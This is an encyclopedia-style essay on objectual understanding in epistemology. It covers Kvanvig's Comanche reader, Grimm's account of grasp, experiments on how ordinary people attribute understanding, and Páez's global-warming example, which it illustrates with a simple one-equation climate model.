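# Objectual Understanding: Knowing Facts about a Subject and Grasping How Its Parts Combine

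## What it means to understand a subject matter

Objectual understanding is understanding of a whole subject matter, system or body of information, such as human biology, the New York subway or the American Civil War. Philosophers distinguish it from understanding that something is the case and from understanding why something happened. On a widely held view, it requires both true beliefs about the subject and a grasp of how its parts depend on one another. Philosophers disagree about what this grasp consists of and whether it is a kind of knowledge.

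Suppose two students have learned the same chapter on the petrol engine. Both can recite that the intake valve lets in a mixture of fuel and air, that the piston compresses the mixture, that a spark ignites it and that the exhaust valve lets out the burnt gas. Their teacher then asks what happens if the intake valve sticks open, which the chapter did not cover. The first student has no answer. The second works out that the rising piston will push the mixture back out through the open valve, so hardly any pressure will build up, the spark will ignite little or nothing, and the cylinder will stop helping to turn the engine. We would naturally say that only the second student understands the engine, although both would do equally well in a test of recall.

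Stephen Grimm (2011), in *The Value of Understanding*, makes a similar point about Newton's second law. A student can know from a reliable teacher that force equals mass times acceleration and still not grasp how the law works. Grimm also cites Philip Kitcher's observation that students may do well on test questions that call for rote learning but badly on those that require them to apply the law to particular cases.

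### Three kinds of understanding

Philosophers distinguish three kinds of understanding, each named after a common English construction for reporting it. Grimm's *Understanding* (2009) gives an example of each. "Mary understands that her class starts in an hour" ascribes propositional understanding, whose object is a single claim. "Mary understands why the coffee spilled" ascribes understanding-why, and "Mary understands the New York City subway system" ascribes objectual understanding. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding in Epistemology* notes that Duncan Pritchard has at times called understanding-why "atomistic" understanding and objectual understanding "holistic" understanding.

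Grimm uses the related verb "to know" to show that grammar is an imperfect guide to these differences. "Mary knows the New York City subway system" could mean that she has ridden on it, that she knows many truths about its history and routes, or that she knows how it works. Only the third meaning comes close to understanding. People have this meaning in mind when they concede that Paul knows a lot about Congress but insist that he does not really know Congress.

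Authors also disagree about how to classify understanding-why. Some, including Kvanvig, count it as propositional. On their analysis, Mary understands why the coffee spilled if and only if she understands, or knows, a proposition that correctly answers the question "Why did the coffee spill?", such as that it spilled because a knee jostled the table. This analysis has the advantage of giving her understanding a clear object. Grimm doubts that it captures everything Mary has achieved, and treats understanding-why as understanding a very small system.

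Emma Gordon (2012), in *Is There Propositional Understanding?*, questions whether propositional understanding is a real category. She examines sentences of the form "I understand that X" and argues that each reports some other state. Many report knowledge. A traveller who says "I understand that my flight was cancelled" means that she knows it, and Gordon expects that she would switch to "know" if a fellow traveller asked whether that was what she meant. Other speakers are hedging, like a woman who tells her sister "I understand that the train leaves at seven o'clock" while aware that she has not checked the latest timetable. The phrase can also soften a reproach. A woman who has no doubt that she and her partner agreed to call each other may still say "I understand that we have an agreement" when he comes home very late.

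In a harder group of cases, "understands that" seems to credit someone with more than knowledge of one fact, as when a speaker says that a laboratory expert understands that he must be careful around certain chemicals. Gordon agrees, and says the speaker is also crediting him with understanding why he must be careful, or how to handle dangerous chemicals in general. She also considers Kvanvig's suggestion that propositional understanding is abstracted from the understanding of a subject matter, so that a police officer understands that Jimmy used a knife only if he understands the murder as a whole. She replies that "propositional understanding" would then describe one of the things that people with objectual understanding can do, not a separate kind of understanding whose object is a proposition. Her main evidence is her own judgement of how speakers would rephrase themselves if pressed,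 which is plausible for her examples but is not a survey of usage. If she is right, philosophers who want to compare understanding with knowledge should set "understands that" aside and study the other two constructions.

### How the parts combine

Linda Zagzebski, Stephen Grimm and John Greco have each briefly described what a person grasps in understanding a subject. In a passage from *On Epistemology* (2009) that Cheng-Hung Tsai quotes at length in *Technê and Understanding* (2014), Zagzebski writes that understanding involves grasping "relations of parts to other parts" and perhaps also the relation of parts to a whole. The relations may be spatial, as between the sites in a city, temporal, as in a piece of music, or causal. In the abstract of an earlier paper, *Recovering Understanding* (2001), Zagzebski gives automobiles, works of art and a person's character as examples of structures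 that people comprehend in this way. She thinks that the mind represents such structures in some form other than propositions, for example through visualisation or diagrams.

Grimm takes the object of understanding to be a system or structure with "parts or elements that depend upon one another in various ways". He stresses that the parts must be able to take different values. For example, a subway line can be running or closed and a train can be early or late, and whether a passenger makes her connection depends on both. He leaves open whether the object of understanding is the actual tracks and trains or an abstract representation of them, such as a model, but he notes two points in favour of the abstract answer. First, people can understand Greek mythology or phlogiston theory, even though there is no concrete system for them to understand. Second, a person's understanding of the subway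 can be inaccurate, but the subway itself cannot.

Greco (2018) gives the most compact definition. In *Education and the Transmission of Understanding*, he argues that understanding is "knowledge of a system of dependence relations", which are ways in which one thing varies with another or owes its character to it. He starts from Aristotle, for whom understanding a thing meant knowing its causes, in a broader sense of "cause" than the modern one. If someone asks why a house burned down, one may answer that there was an explosion, that the builders used wood, that the owner wanted the insurance money, or that houses are the sort of thing that can burn. Each answer cites a dependence relation. Greco adds relations that Aristotle's list of four causes leaves out, including logical, mathematical and conceptual ones and the relation of a whole to its parts. A person's understanding becomes deeper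 as she learns more fundamental relations and broader as she learns more diverse ones.

Grimm compares several proposals like these three and finds in all of them the idea that understanding is directed at a complex whose elements relate to and depend on one another. All three formulas explain why an isolated fact is a poor object of understanding and give a reason to deny that the first student understands the engine. Zagzebski's wording is the broadest because it includes relations that are not obviously dependences. For example, a museum may stand north of a station although neither building's position depends on the other's.

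Greco and Zagzebski disagree more sharply about knowledge. Greco thinks understanding consists entirely of knowledge. On his view, someone who knows that a fire set off a combustible gas has some understanding of why there was an explosion. Her understanding grows as she learns more causes and how they connect, and she never needs to add a practical skill. He infers that lectures can in principle pass on understanding, just as a witness can pass on a fact, though he thinks the best teachers also show students how to find things out for themselves. Zagzebski denies that anyone can acquire understanding by testimony. She connects understanding with mastering an art or skill, and she holds that people who understand can always tell that they do, whereas people may know something without knowing that they know it. Grimm challenges the claim that people can always tell when they understand, pointing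 to the many connections people have wrongly thought they saw, such as the one between black bile and melancholy.

Grimm's position lies between the two. *Is Understanding a Species of Knowledge?* (Grimm 2006) argues that understanding is much like knowledge, since it requires truth and someone who is right only by luck may lack it. His later survey compares understanding to know-how, a kind of knowledge that consists in an ability. On Greco's account, the first student must be missing some knowledge about the engine, namely how one event in it depends on another. On Grimm's, he lacks an ability, and he might still lack it after hearing every such dependence described.

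### Grasp, truth and opaque models

Grimm tries to define the metaphor of "grasping" more precisely. A person can grasp a baseball by closing a hand around it, or grasp a simple lever by working it and seeing what the movement does to the rest of the mechanism. Grimm models mental grasping on the second sense. On his account, to grasp a system is to be able to anticipate how a change in one part would lead, or fail to lead, to changes in another. He connects this with the work of the philosopher of science James Woodward, who ties understanding to the ability to answer questions about what would have happened if things had been different. In the spilled coffee example, one such question is whether the cup would have tipped over if the woman's knee had struck the table more gently.

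The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding* (2021) describes a later version of Grimm's idea that uses diagrams of causes. In one such diagram, an arrow runs from a variable Z to a variable S, and others run from S to X and R. To grasp the diagram as Grimm requires, a person must be able to imagine a new value for Z and follow its effects through S to X and R, not just memorise where the arrows go. Emily Sullivan and Kareem Khalifa accept that understanding involves abilities but deny that these set it apart from knowledge. Sullivan points out that ordinary knowledge also involves responsiveness to change, since I know that the traffic light is red only if I would have noticed had it been green. Khalifa argues that the abilities involved in understanding are the ones scientists already use when they test explanations and discard the bad ones.

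Philosophers also ask how much of what a person believes about a subject must be true for her to understand it. A state is factive if nobody can be in it on the basis of falsehoods. Knowledge is the standard example, since nobody can know that a shop is open when it is shut. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most authors think understanding-why is also factive, but they disagree about objectual understanding. If one false belief about a minor detail ruled it out, hardly any expert would understand her own field. But if false beliefs never ruled it out, someone with a coherent delusion about some events could count as understanding them. Many authors therefore look for a middle position on which only the central beliefs must be true.

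The requirement of truth becomes especially awkward with opaque models. A predictive model is a computer program that takes in data about a case and returns a forecast or a classification, and it is opaque when its users cannot follow how it gets from the data to the result. An email filter may be opaque to its owner, who sees some messages land in the junk folder without knowing why. Andrés Páez (2019), in *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, notes that some models, such as deep neural networks, are opaque by design, whereas simpler ones may be opaque only to people without the necessary background. He argues that a person could inspect all the numerical weights inside a deep network, and the data used to train it, and still not understand its particular decisions. Such a person would resemble the student who can recite every part of the engine.

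### How understanding returned to philosophy

Philosophers were interested in understanding in antiquity and have returned to it fairly recently. The Greek word *episteme*, from which epistemology takes its name, is usually translated as "knowledge", but several scholars of Plato and Aristotle prefer "understanding", because a person with *episteme* has a systematic view of a subject and can explain why things are so. Later philosophers turned to how anyone can know a single proposition, such as that he has two hands. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions two possible reasons for the shift, the rise of scepticism in the ancient world and the religious wars of early modern Europe, which made it urgent to tell good claims to knowledge from bad ones.

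Philosophers of science neglected understanding deliberately. Carl Hempel, who did much to make explanation a respectable topic again in the mid-twentieth century, wanted to keep explanation separate from understanding. In his day, the word "understanding" suggested a feeling, often of familiarity, which a bad explanation can produce as well as a good one. Conspiracy theories, for example, satisfy many people. Hempel held that science needs accounts that observers can test objectively, whatever their effect on an audience. He and Wesley Salmon therefore treated understanding as a by-product of explanation and, according to Páez, left any remaining questions about it to psychology.

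Michael Friedman replied in 1974 that a state can have a psychological side without being merely subjective. Knowledge involves belief, yet few people conclude that knowledge is merely subjective. Jaegwon Kim added that people seek explanations because they want to understand, so a theory of explanation that ignores understanding leaves out the purpose of explanation. Henk de Regt later distinguished the feeling of understanding from understanding itself and argued that a person can have either without the other. Psychological research supports at least the claim that people can have the feeling without the understanding. Frank Keil found that people often believe they understand how a helicopter gains lift, or how pedals drive a bicycle, when they are badly mistaken. Hempel was therefore right to distrust the feeling, but this is no objection to understanding when philosophers define it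 by what a person can explain or work out.

Epistemologists returned to the subject for other reasons. Catherine Elgin argued in the 1990s that philosophers cannot make sense of what science and art achieve if they consider only knowledge, and Zagzebski complained that her colleagues had studied one intellectual good at the expense of others. Grimm connects the revival with the long effort to define knowledge after Edmund Gettier's examples of justified beliefs that are true only by luck. As philosophers distinguished more ways for a belief to be in good standing, they began to ask which were worth having. Kvanvig and Pritchard both concluded that understanding has a distinctive value that knowledge lacks. This assumes that the two are different states. Kvanvig's best-known argument for the difference concerns a reader who learns from a history book that is accurate only by accident.

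## A reader who knows the history of the Comanche

The Comanche are a Native American people who dominated the southern plains of North America in the eighteenth century. In *The Value of Knowledge and the Pursuit of Understanding* (2003), Kvanvig imagines someone who has read about this period and can correctly answer any question about it. She answers from memory and believes what she says. But most history books about it are full of errors, and she happened to pick up an accurate one, with no reason to prefer it to the others. If she had picked up a different book, almost everything she believes about the Comanche would be false.

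Kvanvig holds that this reader understands the Comanche's dominance of the plains but does not have knowledge of it. His argument runs as follows:

1. To know a body of information, a person must know many of the truths that make it up.
2. Nobody knows a truth that she believes correctly only by luck.
3. The reader's beliefs about the Comanche are true only by luck, so she does not know this body of information.
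4. Her beliefs are nevertheless true, and she grasps how the facts hang together, which is enough for understanding.
5. She therefore understands without knowing, and understanding is not a kind of knowledge.

Because of Gettier's examples, most philosophers accept that luck can rule out knowledge. It is more controversial whether true beliefs and a grasp of their connections are enough for understanding. Kvanvig argues that they are. He thinks we judge whether someone knows something by looking at how her belief came to match the world. But to judge whether she understands, we look at whether she sees how the facts explain one another, which is "internal to cognition". He also appeals to how we would describe the case. If we learned about the other books, we might say that the reader was lucky to understand anything about the Comanche, which implies that she does understand. We should not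 say that she was lucky to know, since this kind of luck leaves her without knowledge.

Kvanvig draws the same conclusion about Swampman, an imaginary creature that the philosopher Richard Foley discussed. Lightning strikes a swamp and happens to form a person with true beliefs about almost everything. Foley thinks Swampman knows a great deal, but Kvanvig thinks he has understanding and no knowledge.

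### Luck in the source and luck in the grasp

Luck could determine which claims a reader comes to believe or whether she connects them correctly. In Kvanvig's story, it determines only which claims she believes. A student might instead learn the same facts from a good book in a good library, then pick one at random as the reason for the Comanche's success. If he picks correctly, he is right about the connection only by luck, and few people would say he understands it. Kvanvig can agree, because this student does not see how the facts fit together.

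Grimm argues that luck in the source of a belief can prevent understanding too. In one example, the CIA slips a hallucinogenic drug into Albert's coffee. Albert hallucinates his dog bumping into a table and a vase falling to the floor, and concludes that the bump made the vase fall. By coincidence, this is really happening in front of him, so his beliefs about it are all true, including his belief about the cause. Grimm still thinks that Albert does not understand why the vase fell, since the drug could just as easily have made him see a cat or a Frisbee hit the table.

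In another example, Becky sees a chestnut shatter as a blacksmith's hammer hits it. She concludes that the blow shattered it, and she is right. But the blacksmith usually heats the anvil until the chestnuts explode by themselves, and he times his hammer to graze each one as it explodes. Today he forgot to heat the anvil. On almost any other occasion Becky would have drawn the same conclusion and been wrong, so Grimm denies that she understands why the chestnut shattered.

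Albert's example is a bigger problem for Kvanvig than Becky's. Becky sees the hammer and the chestnut accurately but is lucky in how she connects them, so Kvanvig could say that her grasp is defective and keep his verdict on the Comanche reader. He can't say the same of Albert, who reasons sensibly from what he seems to see and is lucky only in where those appearances come from.

Grimm then points out that Kvanvig leaves a detail of the Comanche story unclear. An expert might have written the accurate book, which is surrounded by bad ones, or it might be a bad book that is accurate by accident. Suppose its author did no research and invented every claim, and all of them turned out to be true. A reader might cleverly piece these claims together into an explanation of the Comanche's success. Grimm accepts that she has achieved something, but he thinks understanding the Comanche requires a less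 accidental connection to them. He concludes that in this version she has neither knowledge nor understanding.

If an expert wrote the book, Grimm thinks that the reader may have both knowledge and understanding. He borrows an example from John Hawthorne, in which six children each pick a different book at random and memorise what it gives as the capital of Austria. Only one book has the correct answer, Vienna. Hawthorne reports that when he asks people which child knows the capital, they choose the one with that book rather than answering "none of them". A person can therefore have knowledge even if she found a good source partly by luck. Our judgement changes if we learn that someone wrote all six books with a Ouija board, or if a reader has just believed twenty books of lies on other subjects before reaching the good one on the Comanche. In the second case, Grimm says, we are equally hesitant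 to credit her with knowledge and with understanding. Kvanvig's argument therefore fails in both versions of the story. If the author was an expert, the reader may have knowledge after all, and if the author made everything up, the reader does not understand.

### What ordinary people say about the cases

Kvanvig and Grimm both rely on what people would naturally say about these examples. In *Folk Attributions of Understanding*, Wilkenfeld, Plunkett and Lombrozo report five experiments on how people judge such cases. They recruited adults in the United States through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Participants read a short story and rated, from 1 to 7, how much they agreed that its main character knew or understood something. The researchers excluded participants who made mistakes in a comprehension test. If ordinary people think as Kvanvig does, luck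 should lower their ratings of knowledge more than their ratings of understanding.

| Story | Participants | Effect of luck on the ratings | Knowledge compared with understanding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Becky and the chestnut; each person rated either knowledge or understanding | 154 | No significant drop when she saw a rare real hammer blow; a clear drop when she hallucinated the blow | No significant difference |
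| Becky and the chestnut; each person rated both | 46 | High ratings for the rare blow; ratings near the midpoint for the hallucination | No significant difference |
| Swampman explains the orbit of Mercury | 80 | A small but significant drop | No significant difference |
| A Comanche reader finds the one accurate book | 82 | No significant drop | Higher ratings for knowledge |
| A Comanche reader trusts a book by a hallucinating writer | 98 | A drop for everything except knowing the history | Higher ratings for knowledge |

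Ratings differed greatly between the two kinds of luck. In a variant of the chestnut experiment, the researchers asked whether Becky knew, or understood, *that* the chestnut exploded. The average ratings were 6.62 for knowledge and 6.50 for understanding when she saw the rare real blow, and 4.22 and 4.33 when she hallucinated it.

The Comanche experiments come closest to Kvanvig's own example. In one, a woman named Rebecca reaches for an inaccurate history book, but someone else takes it first and she settles for the accurate one beside it. Participants credited her with knowledge and understanding as readily as they did a reader in an ordinary library. In the other, Rebecca reads a book whose author was on drugs and hallucinated everything he wrote, such as that the Comanche trained for three hours a day, but it all happened to be true. This luck significantly lowered the ratings for knowing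 why the Comanche dominated the plains, understanding why they did, and understanding the history of their dominance, but not for knowing that history. If Kvanvig were right, the luck should have lowered ratings of understanding less than ratings of knowledge, but it lowered them more.

That last result may be fragile. Wilkenfeld and colleagues repeated the experiment with 107 people, who had to choose whether Rebecca "really" knew (or understood) or "only thought" she did. When the writer had hallucinated, participants split about evenly on every question, and their answers about knowing and understanding did not differ significantly.

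The experiments give Kvanvig no support, but they do not confirm all of Grimm's judgements either. He expected people to deny that Becky understands when she sees the one real hammer blow, but they readily said that she does. The finding that people treat knowledge and understanding alike rests mostly on failures to find a difference, and the first three experiments had only about 20 people in each group, so they could have missed a small one. The researchers also excluded 132 people from the first experiment for misreading details of the story. Even a firm result would show only how people use the words, and a philosopher could still argue that they ought to use them differently.

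### The memoriser problem

Participants learned that Rebecca could answer any question about the Comanche from stored information, but they were not told that she saw how the facts fitted together. They rated her knowledge above her understanding overall, whether or not luck was involved. In the Swampman story, participants were told that he "sees all the connections among the things he says", and their ratings for knowledge and understanding did not differ. This difference between the stories may matter, but the researchers did not test its effect, and the experiments varied in other ways too. Still, one would expect this pattern if people want more than correct answers from someone who understands.

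Kvanvig also requires more than knowledge of the facts. He credits his reader with understanding because she grasps how the facts fit together. Someone could memorise the whole chapter without this grasp, and so know that the Comanche rode exceptionally well and that they dominated the plains. A teacher might add that they dominated the plains *because* they rode so well, but he can memorise that too. If the teacher then explains that good riding helped because it let them strike and withdraw quickly, he can memorise the explanation and still be able only to repeat it.

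Grimm gives two examples of people who accept that one thing depends on another without seeing how. When all the gauges in his 1991 Volkswagen stop working, a mechanic tells him that the cause is a bad ignition switch. He has an excellent reason to believe this, but no idea how a bad switch could affect the gauges. Similarly, a student may accept on her teacher's word that a proof explains a theorem, and that the key step is that one number is divisible by another. She may still not see how the theorem depends on that step. Even if the teacher spells out every dependence and the student accepts each one, she may never follow the proof.

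Lewis Carroll described a similar difficulty in an 1895 dialogue between Achilles and a tortoise. The tortoise accepts the premises of an argument but not its conclusion. Achilles asks him to accept a further premise, that if the first premises are true, the conclusion must be true. The tortoise accepts this too but still does not draw the conclusion, however many such premises Achilles writes down. Drawing a conclusion is something a person does with premises, and the memoriser seems to lack something of this kind.

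### Grasp as an ability to draw inferences

Alison Hills thinks that he lacks certain abilities. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Hills requires six abilities for understanding-why. A person must be able to follow someone else's explanation, put it in their own words, work out the conclusion from the reason, and supply the reason when given the conclusion. They must also be able to do the last two in similar cases where the details differ. Hills allows that people can have these abilities to different degrees and that some cases may call for other abilities.

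In one of her examples, someone believes, on good authority, that eating meat is wrong because of how animals suffer on modern farms. If a friend asks him about eating fish, or animals kept in better conditions, he may have no answer. Similarly, the memoriser can repeat that the Comanche's riding explains their dominance, but he cannot work out what might have happened if their rivals had ridden just as well. Even if he memorised answers to many what-if questions, a teacher could always think of one he had not prepared for.

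Christoph Kelp objects that an omniscient being would surely understand everything, even if it never drew an inference. People who identify grasp with an ability can reply that this begs the question, since they deny that knowing every truth is enough for understanding. They can also reply that the being might be able to draw inferences without ever doing so. Kelp's example would count against their view only if the being were unable to draw inferences, and it is much less obvious that such a being would understand everything it knew.

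Another difficulty is that the abilities may result from grasp rather than constitute it. We would naturally say that a historian can answer new questions about the Comanche because she sees how their riding, wars and trade affected one another. Hills's list helps us recognise people who understand, but it does not specify what in their minds gives them these abilities.

### Grasp as non-propositional knowledge

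Grimm wants to count understanding as knowledge, but he accepts that no list of propositions is enough for it. In his 2006 paper he suggests that some beliefs are "thicker" than others because they combine accepting a claim with grasping it. His later *Understanding as Knowledge of Causes* develops this idea by comparing understanding with *a priori* knowledge, roughly knowledge that a person can gain by reasoning alone.

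Suppose a calculator shows me that 207 + 86 = 293. I now know a truth that could not have been otherwise. If a mathematician tells me that it could not have been otherwise, I know that too. But I do not know it *a priori* until I see for myself that these two numbers could not add up to anything else. Following Laurence BonJour, Grimm argues that I then see primarily a relation between the numbers rather than a proposition about them. I can state the relation in a proposition, but accepting the proposition does not by itself allow me to see the relation.

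Grimm thinks that "knowing the cause" is ambiguous in the same way. It can mean accepting, on good grounds, that one thing happened because of another. It can also mean seeing how a change in one thing would or would not change the other. Grimm holds that seeing this is enough for at least some understanding. He calls this second reading the "modal model", and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it as non-propositional knowledge of causes. On this view, the memoriser knows the causes of the Comanche's dominance in the first sense but not the second.

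However, Grimm is not sure that anyone can be in this position. Someone who believes that the Comanche dominated the plains because they rode well presumably has some idea that they would have done less well if they had ridden badly. If he has no such idea, he may just be repeating words, in which case he does not know the cause in either sense. If he does have it, he already understands a little. Grimm thinks understanding comes in degrees. A cook who knows that chopping onions makes her eyes water has some understanding of why they water, and a chemist who knows which sulphur compounds are responsible has more. So the memoriser may be a less clear example of knowledge without understanding than he first appears.

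In the same paper Grimm returns to the Comanche and accepts a larger role for luck than he did in 2006. He suggests that when we judge whether someone has an ability, we may care more about whether she has it than about how she got it. If this is right, a person can understand by luck, but she can also have knowledge of causes by luck, so Kvanvig's reader still does not show that a person can have one without the other. Grimm is tentative because he finds it unclear how to apply Kvanvig's test of what we focus on when we make such judgements.

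Pritchard objects to the comparison with *a priori* knowledge. We can see by reasoning alone that a sum could not be different, but we have to learn from experience that an ignition switch controls the gauges. This weakens the analogy, though Grimm says his account of causes can stand without it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises a problem that bears more directly on objectual understanding. Someone can understand chemistry without knowing what caused it, and mathematics has no cause at all. Grimm replies that he means "cause" broadly enough to include other dependence relations. This helps explain how someone can understand why 2 × 2 = 4, but it is less clear that understanding mathematics as a whole consists mainly of grasping dependences.

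### Grasp as more knowledge of the ordinary kind

Other philosophers think that the memoriser does not know enough. Peter Lipton wrote that people move from knowing that something is so to understanding why by acquiring "simply more knowledge: knowledge of causes". Paulina Sliwa argues that propositional knowledge is both necessary and sufficient for understanding. On such views, the driver who does not understand his dead gauges lacks facts about how the switch connects to them, and he will understand once he knows those facts. This is plausible for many everyday cases, where one more piece of information makes everything clear, but it is hard to see how more facts could help a student who knows every step of a proof and cannot follow it.

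Belkoniene, in *Rational Understanding* (2023), tries to answer this difficulty without giving up propositional knowledge. He holds that to grasp an explanation is to know, by inference, *the way in which* one thing depends on another according to that explanation. Suppose a biology teacher tells a student that mammals need oxygen because their cells use it to function. The student grasps this explanation if she infers how the cells use it, for example that they use it to make ATP, a molecule they need to function. She can then work out that cells without oxygen could not make ATP and would stop functioning.

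Belkoniene developed this view from an earlier one by Mark Newman, who requires more of the student. Newman thinks she must infer *why* the cause has its effect. In the oxygen example, she would need to know a good deal about the cell's chemistry, including which properties of oxygen allow cells to use it as they do. Belkoniene thinks this is too demanding, because the student can connect the parts of the explanation once she knows how the cells use oxygen.

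He also argues that Grimm does not need a special insight into how things could have been different. The student can answer what-if questions because she knows a proposition about the role of oxygen. The same knowledge gives her a kind of know-how, since she knows how to use the explanation to account for mammals' need for oxygen. Belkoniene's account therefore combines propositional knowledge with the ability that Hills emphasises.

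The memoriser is still a problem for Belkoniene's view. He could memorise that oxygen is involved in producing ATP, just as he memorised that the Comanche rode well. Belkoniene can exclude him by requiring people to reach this knowledge through their own inferences. But then the inferences matter more than the additional proposition, and Belkoniene's view is closer to Hills's than it first appears.

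Belkoniene disagrees with Hills about evidence. She imagines a student who has read about Napoleon's tactical skill and concluded that he was a great leader. A history teacher whom the student trusts then denies this, but only because he irrationally dislikes Napoleon. The student doesn't know about the teacher's bias but ignores him anyway. Hills thinks the student still understands why Napoleon was great. Belkoniene replies that the student's evidence no longer supports the explanation, so he is only making a lucky guess when he accepts it.

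This objection does not apply to Kvanvig's reader, who has no reason to distrust her book. Belkoniene agrees with Kvanvig that understanding can survive some luck that destroys knowledge, and he denies that a person must know the central claims about something to understand it. His account of grasp suggests how this could be so. The reader can know how, according to her book, the Comanche's dominance depended on their riding, and it is no accident that she is right about what the book says. Luck affects only whether the book is right about the Comanche. For Grimm, this would not be enough for understanding if the author had made everything up, because the reader would have grasped the logic of a story that merely happened to be true.

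## Knowing the cause of global warming without understanding it

Páez describes a man who knows only one thing about global warming, that a rise in greenhouse gases has caused most of it. He has heard this often from serious newspapers and science programmes, but he has never thought about how the gases have this effect. Páez grants that the man knows why the Earth is warming but denies that he understands why, because the man can't answer what-if questions about it. He has no idea, for example, what would happen to global temperatures after a volcanic eruption as large as Krakatoa's in 1883, or if all human activity stopped.

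Baumberger (2011), in *Types of understanding*, gives a similar example, in which someone hears the explanation from a reliable climate scientist. He adds that to understand why the Earth is warming, she must have her own reasons for accepting the explanation, besides the scientist's word.

### A climate model with one equation

A very simple model of the climate shows what Páez's man is missing. It consists of one equation:

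T = [S(1−a)/(4eσ)]^(1/4)

- T is the average temperature of the Earth's surface in kelvin (K). Water freezes at about 273 K.
- S is the power of the sunlight that reaches a square metre facing the sun above the atmosphere, 1361 watts.
- a is the Earth's reflectivity, or albedo, the share of sunlight that it reflects straight back into space. It is about 0.30.
- e is the effective emissivity, the share of the surface's heat radiation that in effect escapes to space. Here it is 0.61.
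- σ is the Stefan–Boltzmann constant, 5.67 × 10⁻⁸ W/m²K⁴, which relates the temperature of an ideal radiator to the power it gives off.

The Earth catches as much sunlight as a flat disc of the same radius, but its surface has four times the area of that disc. Dividing S by 4 therefore gives the average sunlight per square metre, about 340 watts. The Earth absorbs 70 per cent of this, or 238 watts, and loses eσT⁴ watts per square metre to space. If it absorbs more than it loses, it warms and therefore radiates more, until the two amounts match. Setting S(1−a)/4 equal to eσT⁴ and solving for T gives the equation.

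With these values, T is about 288 K, or 15°C, close to the Earth's actual average. This match is not evidence for the model, because 0.61 is the value of e that makes the equation fit.

Greenhouse gases affect the temperature through e. They absorb some of the heat that the surface radiates and send part of it back down, so a smaller share escapes. If e falls to 0.60, the surface has to warm by about 1.2 K before it loses as much heat as it absorbs. An eruption mainly affects a. Its sulphur dioxide forms a haze of droplets high in the atmosphere, which reflects sunlight. If the haze raises a to 0.31, the Earth absorbs about 235 watts per square metre instead of 238, and the surface cools by about 1 K.

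| Situation | a | e | T |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting values | 0.30 | 0.61 | 288.1 K |
| Haze from an eruption | 0.31 | 0.61 | 287.0 K |
| More greenhouse gas | 0.30 | 0.60 | 289.3 K |
| Both together | 0.31 | 0.60 | 288.2 K |
| No greenhouse effect | 0.30 | 1.00 | 254.6 K |

The figure of 0.31 is an illustration, not an estimate for Krakatoa. The calculation also ignores feedbacks. For example, cooler air holds less water vapour, a greenhouse gas, so the initial cooling would lead to more. On the other hand, the equation gives the temperature after the climate has settled, and an eruption would cool the Earth less than that because volcanic haze clears within a few years, before the oceans have fully cooled. The model is therefore more useful for explaining why an eruption would cool the Earth than for estimating by how much.

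The man in Páez's example knows that greenhouse gases affect temperature, which is the link between e and T in the model. That link doesn't help him with Krakatoa, because an eruption acts mainly on a. To work out the answer, he needs to know that incoming sunlight and outgoing heat must balance, and that a and e affect opposite sides of this balance. If he learned as a separate fact that volcanic haze cools the Earth, he could answer the original question, but he still couldn't say what would happen if a volcano erupted while greenhouse gases were rising. Someone who sees that both changes act on the same balance can work out that they would partly or wholly cancel out.

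Answering Páez's other question, about the end of all human activity, takes more than this equation. Much of the carbon dioxide already in the air would stay there for centuries, so e would remain low. But the reflective haze from power stations and ships would wash out within weeks, which would lower a. The Earth might therefore warm a little at first. To work this out, a person has to know what determines a and e, as well as how they affect the temperature.

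### Understanding-why on a local scale

Páez concludes from his example that understanding-why is objectual understanding on a local scale, and he later applies this to the decisions of opaque models. His argument has three steps:

1. A person who understands why the Earth is warming can answer what-if questions about it.
2. Her ability to answer them depends largely on her understanding of a larger subject, including the structure, chemistry and behaviour of the atmosphere.
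3. Understanding why the Earth is warming is therefore a local variety of objectual understanding, and there is "no genuine distinction" between the two kinds.

The first two steps show at most that understanding-why depends on objectual understanding. A translator of Polish has to know Polish, but translating is not a kind of knowing Polish. Páez needs a further reason to think that understanding-why is a case of objectual understanding.

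He credits the argument to Grimm, but Grimm has different grounds for his view that the object of understanding-why is a very small system. Grimm suggests that someone who understands why the coffee spilled rather than staying upright grasps a "mini" structure of the same sort as the subway, because she sees what the difference between these outcomes depends on. He concludes only that the two objects are more alike than the grammar makes them seem.

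This comparison supports Páez's view better than his own premises do. When a person follows a drop in e through to a rise in T, she understands both why greenhouse gases warm the surface and how a small system works. She does not seem to do two different things. If a system this small can count as a subject matter, understanding-why is a case of objectual understanding. This doesn't make the distinction empty, because the same person might know nothing about winds, clouds or ocean currents, and we would then hesitate to say that she understands the climate. Páez calls understanding-why a "localized variety" of objectual understanding, but he also calls the two "different species of the same genus", which would make neither a variety of the other.

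It is also unclear how much of the surrounding system a person needs to understand. If the amount of absorbed sunlight stays the same, the climate equation reduces to

new T = old T × (old e/new e)^(1/4).

This version contains neither S nor a, so someone could work out that lowering e from 0.61 to 0.60 warms the surface by about 1.2 K even if she had never heard of reflectivity. She couldn't answer the question about Krakatoa, but it would be odd to deny that she understands why greenhouse gases warm the Earth. Páez's volcano question may therefore test for more than his conclusion requires.

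Pritchard, who separates the two kinds of understanding, gives an example in which the surrounding system matters even less. Faulty wiring burns down a house. If the owner knows that a damaged wire can get hot enough to ignite wood, he understands why his house burned down, although he may understand very little about electricity or combustion. If he wrongly blames vandals, Pritchard says, he does not understand why it burned down at all, whereas most philosophers allow that people can understand a whole subject despite some mistakes. Grimm could reply that the owner still grasps a small structure of wire, heat and timber, since he can tell, for instance, that the house would have survived if a fuse had cut off the current in time. The example is therefore good evidence that a person can understand why something happened without mastering a subject, but not that he can do so without grasping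 how a few things depend on one another.

### Hills's abilities and the volcano

The abilities that Hills lists, and that the memoriser of the Comanche's history lacked, do not include any that mention a surrounding system. In Baumberger's shorter adaptation of the list, a person must be able to explain how warming depends on greenhouse gases, infer the warming from a rise in the gases, and do the same for similar cases, such as a rise half as large.

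Páez's man fails this test, since he can only repeat that the gases cause warming. But someone who knows about e and has never heard of a could pass it, because the test covers only cases similar to the original one. A volcanic eruption is not a similar case, since it is a different cause rather than a different amount of the same cause. Hills's account therefore supports Páez's verdict about the man but not his suggestion that the man would need to understand a much larger body of knowledge.

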